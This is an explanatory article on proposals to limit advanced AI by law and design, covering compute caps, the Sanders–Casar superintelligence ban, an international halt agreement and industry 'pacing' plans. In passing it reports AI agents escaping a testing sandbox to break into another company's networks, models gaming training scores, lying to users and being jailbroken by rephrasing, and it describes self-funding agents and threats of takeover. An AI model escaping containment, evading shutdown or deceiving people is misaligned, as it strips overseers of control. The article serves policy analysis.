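# Limiting advanced AI by law and by design: rules on what it can think and rules on what it may do

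## What a limit on machine intelligence could restrict

Limits on advanced AI are rules that restrict how capable AI systems may become, what they may do, or how engineers may build them. Governments write some into law, and companies adopt others voluntarily or build them into their products. The debate is mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and superintelligence, which usually means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

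Calls for limits now come from inside the industry as well as from its critics. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, argued in *People must remain in control of the future* that there is good reason to "place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Their plan would require safeguards before each increase in capability, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A bill in the US Congress would ban superintelligence outright, and some American states already have laws on how chatbots may behave with children or on whether software can be a legal person. These limits restrict very different things, and it helps to know roughly how a company makes a frontier model and puts it to work to see what each one restricts.

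### From raw data to a working agent

Developers start by gathering an enormous quantity of text, images and other material for a model to learn from. A rule can first apply when they clean this material, because they can remove anything they don't want the model to learn. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, lists examples of dangerous knowledge among the things this filtering can remove.

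A model is a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In the next stage, pretraining, the model predicts how a stretch of text continues. Software compares the prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. This takes weeks or months, with billions or trillions of examples and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The arithmetic is called compute, and engineers count it in operations (FLOP). The physicist Anthony Aguirre estimated in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that leading models of the time had taken between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. If everyone on Earth did one calculation every five seconds, that many would take around a billion years.

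A government that wants to slow this stage can restrict the hardware. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of March 2026, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers*, would halt construction until Congress passes a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. Aguirre would instead set a legal limit on compute.

A pretrained model is good at continuing text but not yet very useful as an assistant. Developers refine it further, mainly through reinforcement learning: the model attempts a task, such as a programming exercise with a checkable answer, and the training software strengthens whatever led to success. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports that by mid-2025 industry observers estimated that the stages after pretraining used 10 to 20 percent of a model's training compute, up from roughly 1 percent under older methods,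 and that many expected the share to grow. A rule that covered only pretraining would therefore miss much of what makes a model capable.

A model's ability also isn't fixed once training ends. Many models now write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and the same model does reliably better on many tasks when it has more computing time per question. So any definite statement of how capable a model is must specify how much compute it can use.

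The last stage is deployment. A company can offer the model as a chatbot or wrap it in software that turns it into an agent, a system that pursues a task over many steps. The software supplies a goal and some tools, such as a browser, a memory, and perhaps a way to run code. The model writes a command, the software executes it and returns the result, and the loop continues until the task is done. A rule can govern which tools the agent gets and when a person has to approve a step. But a rule that starts at public release comes late for systems that companies use internally, where outsiders see very little. It also comes late for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and modify, because nobody can recall them once they are published.

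### Capability, action and design

A capability limit is a rule on how able an AI system may be, regardless of its use. The clearest current example is the bill that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on September 23, 2026, as Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Under the sponsors' summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban developing or deploying any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It would also ban any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Because the ban includes systems that only match human performance, its threshold is well below what most people mean by superintelligence. And because it covers development, a laboratory that built such a system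 would break the law even if it kept the system on a disconnected computer.

Such rules have a rough precedent in biology. In an early essay for The Hastings Center, *Should Pandora's Brain Be Regulated?*, the bioethicist Jonathan Moreno pointed out that extensive regulation covered experiments that might accidentally produce a "smart" laboratory animal, for example by putting human neurons into a primate embryo. At the time, no regulation covered engineering that might produce a machine with general intelligence.

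An action limit is a rule on what an AI system may do, decide, own or be connected to, regardless of what it is able to do. New York enacted one on October 28, 2026. The law defines a dozen "unsafe" features and prohibits them whenever a companion chatbot interacts with someone under 18 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). From January 1, the state's attorney general can sue a developer over violations, and the penalties could include shutting the chatbot down. The law applies however capable the chatbot is, and the same model may still use these features with adults.

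A design limit is a restriction that engineers build into a system so that it lacks some ability, goal or knowledge. The simplest example is filtering the training data. If a developer removes material on making a pathogen more dangerous before pretraining begins, the model has no such material to learn from. If the developer instead trains a model that has learned this material to refuse questions about it, the model still has the knowledge, and users can sometimes extract it by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

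One law can combine these. The Sanders–Casar bill is mainly a capability limit, but it also includes a design requirement: it would create a federal agency to supervise the removal of particular abilities, such as getting around a shutdown command. Rules also differ in whom they bind. Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to large AI developers, identified for instance by their yearly research spending, because they argue that rules tied to particular models or uses go out of date or miss the main risks. Their proposal leaves open what the law would forbid.

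The law could limit the capability, actions or design of an agent that searches software for security flaws. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a competition in which such an agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. A capability limit would forbid anyone to build the agent if its skill passed a set level, even for a bank that wanted to check its own systems. An action limit would permit the agent but forbid it to probe a network without the owner's consent. A design limit would require a version that can report a flaw but cannot turn it into a working attack.

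### What else a rule can restrict

Intelligence is only part of what makes an AI system powerful. Aguirre distinguishes it from generality (the breadth of what a system can do) and autonomy (how far it acts without people). He thinks the danger lies in combining high levels of all three, which suggests that a rule could restrict generality or autonomy instead of intelligence.

A limit could restrict how fast a model runs. Aguirre estimated in 2025 that about 10^15 to 10^16 operations per second were enough to run a leading model at the speed at which a person handles text. More hardware makes the model faster. A model running at a hundred times human speed knows no more than a slower copy, but it does more than three months of human work in a day. Aguirre therefore wants to cap the compute used to run a model as well as the compute used to train it.

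The number of copies matters for similar reasons. A trained model is a file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run many copies at once. Dean Ball, now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argued on the blog Hyperdimensional that the cost of compute is the only thing intrinsic to AI that keeps agents from replicating endlessly. Any other check on their numbers would have to come from people and institutions.

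A rule could also restrict how long an agent works before a human reviews its work. The longer the interval, the harder it is for anyone to step in before a mistake causes harm. The review could happen after a fixed time, or whenever the agent is about to do something irreversible, such as deleting records or sending a payment.

A limit could also restrict an AI agent's control of money. *Self-Sovereign Agent*, a project on AI systems that could sustain themselves without human involvement, describes a loop in which an agent earns revenue, stores it and spends it on the computing it needs to keep running. A cryptocurrency wallet would make this possible, because whoever holds the cryptographic key controls the funds, and no bank has to verify their identity. Requiring every account to be traceable to a responsible human would obstruct that loop. Ball, who thinks such agents are inevitable,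 opposes a complete ban on them because he expects it would push the law-abiding ones into crime. He would give every agent a permanent identifier and freeze the assets of those that commit crimes.

Rules on connections cover networks, machinery and weapons. In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke a restriction on network access by exploiting weaknesses in the company's internal testing environment. They reached the open internet and got into the networks of Hugging Face, another AI company, but, as Ball notes, they did not copy their weights or try to obtain computers of their own. Ball also imagines a world in which any agent is skilled enough to operate a bulldozer, but only agents tied to a responsible human are allowed to. A rule on weapons could work the same way, or it could ban access outright. In *The Decision Path to Control AI Risks Completely*, Tao (2025) calls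 for limits on AI's access to resources in general, and for physical power switches that no software can reach.

Legal standing is the power to own property, make contracts and answer for wrongs in one's own name. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah enacted laws between 2022 and 2024 that deny legal personhood to AI, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* reports that Tennessee's governor signed a similar exclusion that month, but The Regulatory Review still listed the bill as pending in June. Ohio's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from personhood. By contrast, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed in early summer 2026 to let AI agents own and manage corporations and bear responsibility for them. Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI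 agents* (2026) recounts the proposal and an objection from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who said that nobody can hold such an agent to account because it has no money to lose and no body to imprison.

Finally, a rule could keep AI systems out of the development of new AI. For example, it might let an AI system write any software except the software that trains models. The worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable AI systems, which then do the same. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The company also raised unresolved safety questions about systems that help to build their successors.

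### Where thinking shades into doing

The line between a rule on what AI can think and a rule on what it may do is blurry. Tao writes that an AI system's decisions can drive physical events directly or influence them indirectly. Suppose a law allows a system to give advice but forbids it to act. The system recommends that a factory change its supplier, the manager agrees and places the order, and a firm in another town closes. The ban on acting restricts less when people rarely reject the advice, and very little when they never do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites early evidence that relying on AI tools encourages people to trust their output without enough scrutiny.

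The New York law has the same ambiguity. It is an action limit, but some of the actions it prohibits consist entirely of what a chatbot tells a child.

Code for the next model is the hardest case. Working out a better training method is almost pure thinking, but when the method is written as a program and run on a cluster of chips, it produces a more capable system. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a version of this problem for lawmakers. Suppose a developer uses a model covered by the law to discover a more efficient design, then trains a second model that is small enough to fall outside the law. A legislature would have to decide whether the second model should count as covered because of where its design came from, and whether a third model that the second helps to invent should count too.

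In many cases, a system's intelligence is still easy to tell apart from what it does. A model stored unused on a disk has abilities but has done nothing, and a very simple program that controls a missile can do terrible harm with almost no intelligence.

### Four points of dispute

Proposals differ over which of all these things to restrict. Some people would forbid AI above a fixed level of ability, and some would let the permitted level rise as safety methods improve. Others would restrict only actions, or would have engineers build systems that lack certain abilities from the start. There are also those who reject limits on capability altogether. They divide on four questions:

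- Can anyone measure capability well enough to write a limit on it, whether by training compute, by perplexity (a score for how badly a model predicts text) or by some other yardstick?
- Do limits on action hold when the system is more capable than the people enforcing them?
- If a company or a government broke a limit, could anyone find out, and find out early enough to stop it?
- Would rival states and companies accept a limit in the first place? The Sanders–Casar bill would commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban on superintelligence, whereas Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the country cannot pause because China will not.

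## The case for forbidding AI above a fixed level

The strictest proposal is to ban building AI above a fixed level of ability. Its supporters argue that nobody should build a system much more capable than people, because nobody knows how to control one or could undo the damage if control failed. They need to show only that disaster is likely enough, and irreversible enough, to rule out the usual method of building a technology first and fixing its faults later.

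### From ignorance to a ban

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), give a full version of the argument in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They begin with how developers make models. Training sets a model's weights automatically, so nobody can say with certainty why the model made a particular choice or how it would act in a situation unlike its training, and nobody can adjust the weights by hand to give it a particular goal.

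Their evidence is that developers have failed at much easier problems. People can still word a request so that a model gives answers its developer tried to block. Models exploit loopholes in how training software scores them and sometimes lie to users, although developers have worked hard to prevent both. Sanders and Casar rely on more recent incidents. A September 2026 press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, stressed that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that its agents had escaped onto the internet that summer. It added that Anthropic and Meta had also acknowledged cases of their AI hacking into other companies' systems.

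These cases are good evidence that developers don't reliably control the systems they already have, but weaker evidence about systems that nobody has built. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully defend their view that developers will fail to solve the problem in time. They do give a reason to expect the problem to get harder. A very capable system with a goal that doesn't include human survival could kill people as a side effect of pursuing that goal, or on purpose, to stop them from building a rival. Aguirre argues more generally that people cannot control something they can neither understand nor predict.

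The next premise is that there would be no second chance to make advanced AI safe. Engineers made most technologies safe by studying accidents, but Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. They make a similar argument against relying on defenses and adaptation. Some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, favor the attacker, and even where defense would eventually win, there may be a dangerous period before it catches up.

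In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre argues against building the system even in a sealed laboratory, where it could be tested and destroyed if it proved dangerous. He says a company that has spent a fortune on a system will be under enormous pressure to use it, and somebody may leak or steal it. Scher and colleagues add that researchers can't reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability, so a cautious government would set the limit well below the point where it expects trouble. They also worry that if AI systems take over AI research, AI could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a few months or years.

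The last premise is about how much risk is tolerable. In a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. Scher and colleagues think 10% is more than enough to justify a halt, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. The survey figures are opinions, and most respondents gave a lower one, but the argument would also work with 2% or 3%. Its weaker assumption is that a ban would lower the risk more than the alternatives would, which depends on whether anyone could enforce it.

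### The first compute cap

In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil turned this argument into a draft treaty that set a numerical limit on compute. The treaty would prohibit human-level AI and superintelligence by name. Because those terms are vague, it would also prohibit any system whose development took more than 10^24 operations. Developers using between 10^21 and 10^24 operations would have to follow safety regulations, and those using fewer could continue as before. Member states would meet at least once a year to review these thresholds, since better methods would allow developers to build the same system with less compute.

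In *Taking control*, a companion paper addressed to the governments at Britain's AI Safety Summit, Miotti (2025) explains why the cap is set at 10^24 operations. A run of that size was about the size of ChatGPT, so the cap would stop the race to build ever larger general systems and leave most other work, such as cancer detection, untouched. Under the companies' voluntary policies, development continues until a test shows that a model is dangerous. Miotti would instead put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show that a system is safe before building it, as in other high-risk industries.

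Three more recent proposals also use a compute threshold, though they put it in very different places.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on September 3, 2026, and introduced it on September 23. Their first summary defined superintelligence to include systems that merely match human performance, but the bill counts only systems that beat it in most domains or tasks, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*.

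A less able system could still count under the other half of the definition, which now covers the ability to plan and carry out humanity's destruction as well as its disempowerment. A system that wrote novels and legal briefs badly would qualify if it could design and release a pandemic pathogen.

The bill has a second, much lower threshold. It would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", even for use inside a company. The term means any characteristic that could lead to superintelligence, and the bill lists six, any one of which is enough. One is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) names three others: the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify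 the system's own functions.

Today's models may already be over that line. *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, notes that when the sponsors announced the bill, they said current models can automate research to build smarter AI and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are among the six characteristics the bill lists, so if the sponsors are right about the models, their bill would ban systems that the leading companies run now. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he looks forward to medical breakthroughs from it. That is compatible with Reason's reading, because plenty of medical software has none of the six characteristics. On that reading, though, the bill's title describes only the upper of its two limits.

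Besides its permanent ban, the bill would temporarily pause work on "advanced" AI, which the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines as systems trained on 10^25 operations or more. Aguirre estimates that leading models had already reached that range by early 2025. The pause would start as soon as the bill became law and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. According to Stan, the bill sets no deadline for this, so a slow Congress or a hostile president could prolong the pause by failing to staff the department.

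Companies would have to submit their plans to the department before developing an advanced system and get its final approval before releasing it, Roll Call reports. Any company building or selling advanced AI would also need a charter, according to Stan. Officials would monitor frontier systems at every stage for dangerous abilities. They would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, which for a trained model would presumably mean deleting every copy of its weights. A board of outside experts would advise them.

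Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a term that Sanders and Casar compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face forced dissolution, which the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. Reason objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Covering recklessness matters a good deal if, as Scher and colleagues say, nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities. A research director who went ahead with a training run knowing that it might produce one of the six characteristics could be guilty without intending that result.

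The bill is now S. 5493 in the Senate. Cappelletti reported in September that it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems, endorsed it, arguing that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that campaigns on the same risks, praised the sponsors but declined to back the ban and called for a more measured approach.

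A bill lapses if it has not passed when a Congress ends in January, and Casar is already looking ahead to the next Congress. In an interview released on November 11, he said a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be an important priority and might attract Republicans. When asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to his existing bill. Reason notes that this bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it, so a narrower version would need new drafting.

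### A halt led by the United States and China

A national ban does little if another country builds the system instead. Scher and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up with the American frontier in about six months. If both countries stopped and ignored everyone else, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Their draft agreement is therefore meant to cover the whole world. The United States and China would be the first members of its executive council, which would govern the agreement and stay small so that it could change the rules quickly. Other states would join because they came to share the concern, wanted the security and access to AI infrastructure that members got, or faced sanctions.

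The draft sets two thresholds. It would prohibit any training run above 10^24 operations. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would need the coalition's approval, and inspectors would monitor the run. Below 10^22, developers could train what they liked. The upper threshold is deliberately lower than the amount of computation companies already use. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. People could go on using existing models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale.

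The draft would bar owners from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each did around 10^15 useful operations per second, together they would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and roughly two years to reach 10^24. A small laboratory could therefore work without inspectors, but it could not quietly train a frontier model in any reasonable time. The draft relies on inspectors and intelligence agencies to find larger collections.

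A cap on compute alone would weaken every year, because algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of compute yields, rises as methods improve. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, after five years, a training run of 10^24 operations would produce as capable a model as one of about 2.4 × 10^26 today, which is more than the leading models of early 2025 had used. Progress can also come suddenly, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of about seven. A different way of building AI might need few specialized chips.

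The draft agreement would prohibit research to make general AI models more capable, as well as any research that would make the agreement harder to verify. Scientists could still build AI for particular uses, such as self-driving cars. In permitted medium-sized training runs, developers could use only approved methods, and a novel algorithm would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research. Scher and colleagues write that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they include the ban because capability comes from both compute and algorithms. If only one were limited, progress could continue through the other.

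They admit that a ban has other drawbacks. The world would lose some beneficial AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could expose secrets, and governments could misuse the power to monitor researchers and computing centers. They reply to the last concern that the present course is worse, because if a superintelligence did obey its makers, between one and ten people might control it.

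The halt would last until building superintelligence was no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues suggest what governments might require before lifting it:

- a strong research field with a record, over years, of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend)
- a settled consensus that the methods for aligning a superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems
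- a single, cautious development project under global monitoring.

Governments could add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. All of this could take decades. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. They doubt that AI systems could shorten the pause by doing the alignment research themselves, because early systems may not be able to solve the problem and any that can may already be dangerous.

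The draft mainly restricts training, on the assumption that governments would act before anyone had a model that was dangerous to run. That assumption has held up poorly. Scher and colleagues warned that if a model could substantially automate AI development, the rules would have to cover running it as well, with more invasive controls. Since then, OpenAI has announced its automated research intern. Reason reports that in November 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR found that progress by Anthropic's models on clearly defined tasks had roughly doubled in speed compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research and development. Speeding up research falls short of replacing the researchers, but a government adopting the draft today would have good reason to also limit how companies run their existing models.

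### Aguirre's caps on training and speed

Aguirre already proposes such a limit in Keep the Future Human. He would cap the compute that goes into any output of an AI model at 10^27 operations, and a system's speed at 10^20 operations per second. The countries that host AI systems would impose both caps and could adjust them. He thinks that at least the United States and China would first have to decide, each for its own reasons, not to build superintelligence, and that an international agreement would then assure each that the other was complying.

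Companies would have to start reporting their computing use well before they reached the caps, at 10^25 operations for training and 10^18 operations per second for running. At first they would send regulators good-faith estimates every quarter. Later, each output would carry a cryptographic record of the computing behind it.

These limits are loose. Aguirre estimates that a leading model needs 10^15 to 10^16 operations per second to work at human speed, so a system could run at least 10,000 such copies together without breaking the speed cap. The training cap is at least ten times what he estimated that leading models had used by early 2025. He accepts that caps this high are unlikely to stop artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. They are meant to block a runaway from AGI to superintelligence.

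For AGI itself, Aguirre would rely mostly on the courts at first, because legislation takes time. The makers and operators of a system that combined all three properties would be strictly liable for harm, so a victim would not have to prove carelessness. Each party could have to pay for all the damage, and some executives might face criminal charges. A judge could also order a company to stop training. Developers could escape the harsher rules by showing that their system was weak, narrow or passive, which fits Aguirre's preference for AI tools over independent agents. A licensing system would follow, and developers would have to provide safety guarantees before starting work at the highest levels.

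| Proposal | What it caps | Number | Who imposes it | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence and systems with a precursor characteristic; for a time, all advanced AI | None for the ban; 10^25 training operations for the pause | Congress, through a Department of Artificial Intelligence | Ban: permanently. Pause: until the department has staff and rules |
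| Draft agreement by Scher and colleagues | Training compute, and research on more capable general AI | Prohibition above 10^24 operations; approval needed from 10^22 | A coalition led by the United States and China | Until the danger has passed, possibly decades |
| Aguirre's caps in Keep the Future Human | Compute behind a model's output, and running speed | 10^27 operations; 10^20 operations per second | Countries that host AI systems, under an international agreement | No end date, but adjustable |

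The highest proposed threshold for training compute is a thousand times the lowest, partly because the proposals have different aims. Scher and colleagues want to freeze general AI roughly where it is, because they don't trust anyone to recognize the dangerous level in advance. Aguirre would let it advance further and use other rules to manage it. But the gap also shows how little anyone knows about how much compute it would take to produce a superintelligence, and so whether a compute threshold can prevent one.

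### Forever, or until it is safe

Supporters of a ban disagree about whether it should ever end. Sanders and Casar would make it permanent, arguing in Casar's words that Congress should ban "AI systems too powerful to control". They also distrust the industry's promises. In its September release, Sanders's office recalled that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each said they would stop or pause if their technology outran their safeguards, and accused all three of racing ahead regardless. If a ban ended once somebody showed superintelligence to be safe, such companies would have a strong incentive to announce that they had shown it.

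Most of the other proposals are conditional. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people, including many researchers, signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely. Scher and colleagues designed their agreement to put that statement into practice. Miotti would let one institution, an international consortium, work above the cap during the ban. It would study how to control very capable systems, and could build them once its researchers and world leaders had compelling evidence that it could do so safely. Even some who endorse the Sanders–Casar bill sound closer to supporting a conditional ban. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future".

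The argument for a ban supports a conditional ban better than a permanent one. If the reason for a ban is that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, the case for it weakens as people learn how. A permanent ban needs the stronger claim that nobody could ever control one. Aguirre comes close to making that claim when he calls superhuman general AI inherently uncontrollable. He also thinks that many of the dangers, such as the concentration of power and war between states that fear falling behind, would remain even if the AI reliably did what people wanted. But he too allows that humanity may one day choose to build more powerful and independent systems, provided that it has the scientific understanding to do so safely and that people decide together instead of leaving the choice to a race between companies.

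In practice the two versions are more alike than they sound. A permanent law has no expiry date, but a later Congress could repeal it. The difference is who has to act. Elected politicians would have to vote again to end the Sanders–Casar ban, whereas under the MIRI draft the governments on the council could judge that the conditions had been met. Either way, leaders might not be able to wait for proof. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that world leaders may have to weigh the risk that a secret project builds superintelligence despite the agreement against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves.

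## The case for limits that rise as safety improves

Under an approach called pacing, a limit on capability holds until developers show that a particular safeguard works, and then it rises. A regulator might forbid companies to train agents much better at hacking than today's until they had shown that their test environments could contain the agents they already had. Companies that showed this could build up to the next limit, where they would have to pass a harder test before going further.

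Unlike a conditional ban, which stays at one level until it is lifted, a paced limit would start near the level of the best current models and rise many times. Each generation of models would provide evidence about whether to allow the next.

The idea has strong support inside the companies it would restrict. Constantin reports that 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies signed an open letter on pacing in July 2026. By the end of November, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic had both published their own plans.

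### Slowing down without stopping

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the case in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) after two developments persuaded him. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It did little damage, but Amodei argues that more capable agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that in 6 to 12 months a group of such agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

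If the harm an AI system can do depends on both its capability and its faults, capability can safely grow only as fast as developers remove the faults. Amodei therefore wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. He doesn't want to halt training or technical progress.

Amodei argues for doing this now mainly because researchers can learn a great deal from current models about how training goes right and wrong. When people called for a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of serious deception or cyberattacks. Working on their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes that if researchers spent an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels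 of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk.

On this view, the 2023 draft treaty came too early, because it would have frozen AI when there was much less to learn. A supporter could answer that it would also have prevented agents from breaking into Hugging Face.

Stopping would also mean giving up some of AI's benefits. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The ban that Scher and colleagues propose would let people keep using existing models, so it would give up only what better models could add. For medical research, though, that may be most of the benefit.

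In November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), three of OpenAI's founders, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, had argued that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. They suggested that developers could instead agree to limit how much frontier capability grew each year. This was an early form of pacing, but it would let capability grow each year whether or not safety had improved.

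The case for pacing depends most on the belief that companies can build advanced AI safely. If they can't, going slower only postpones the disaster. Amodei argues that the risk of catastrophe depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the comparison to rolling dice, where the odds are fixed. He says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

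The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he doubts that careful work and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence. He calls even the standard Anthropic aims for "woefully inadequate".

If the hardest problems appear only in the most capable systems, as Scher and colleagues expect, evidence from weaker models might be misleading when it matters most. The best reply is to raise the limits in small steps, so that nobody has to rely on evidence from a model far weaker than the one they are about to build. That works only while capability grows gradually, and recursive self-improvement could make it jump.

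### OpenAI's thresholds

The plan that Altman and Brockman published on November 30 rests on two principles: evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and a requirement that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold. Altman added in a statement that the limits could increase as confidence in safety measures increased and human capabilities grew (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

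Like Amodei, OpenAI's leaders want development to continue, and they call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". But their case for a limit rests on more than the fear that AI will pursue the wrong goals. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes them as writing that even if AI were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". If people can lose control of a well-aligned system because they can't understand it, better alignment alone is never enough to justify raising the limit.

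The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, because much of the other evidence about safety depends on monitoring. Suppose a company plants some forbidden actions in the records of an agent's work and asks its overseers to find them. If the overseers find nearly all of them, the company has some evidence that it can monitor that agent. But if they miss half when a more capable agent does the work, the company has reached the threshold and should go no further until its monitoring improves.

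The case for raising the limits as human capabilities grow is less clear. If people learn to understand more complex systems, they can presumably supervise more capable ones. But if "human capabilities" includes what people can do with AI's help, every better model would raise the limit on the next one, even if safety methods had not improved.

The plan also lacks the main things needed to enforce it. Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as a shared measure of progress, but Constantin notes that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies comply, or what would happen to those that didn't. Altman and Brockman leave society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, commented that OpenAI's post was a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

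Downes's remark is unfair to the principle, because a requirement to demonstrate safeguards could stop a company indefinitely if somebody else judged the demonstration and was free to reject it. Altman and Brockman even allow for a permanent stop, since they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. But the remark is close to the truth about the plan in its present form, because the limit has no number and so nobody could be found in breach of it.

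### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei set out three steps in September, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees. Anthropic committed to this at once, without waiting for its rivals.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support because it is legally difficult, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree on.
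3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China's.

In the November essay, Amodei proposed five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general. He wants federal law to set a minimum in most areas, which states could exceed. He also thinks a company that obeys the law should still be liable for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz, who criticizes much else in the essay, strongly agrees with him about the states and liability.

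The speed limit is the most concrete of the five. Amodei describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum in a passage that the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström quotes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). At one end, AI models write code that filters training data, as they have for years. At the other end, a model builds its successor, which builds another, and no human intervenes or understands what is happening. Amodei says AI can't yet improve itself in this second way but may be able to soon, and that no company should let it.

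He proposes a waiting period to separate the two. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after a company had a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, it could not use that model to make later frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could extend the period substantially. Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable.

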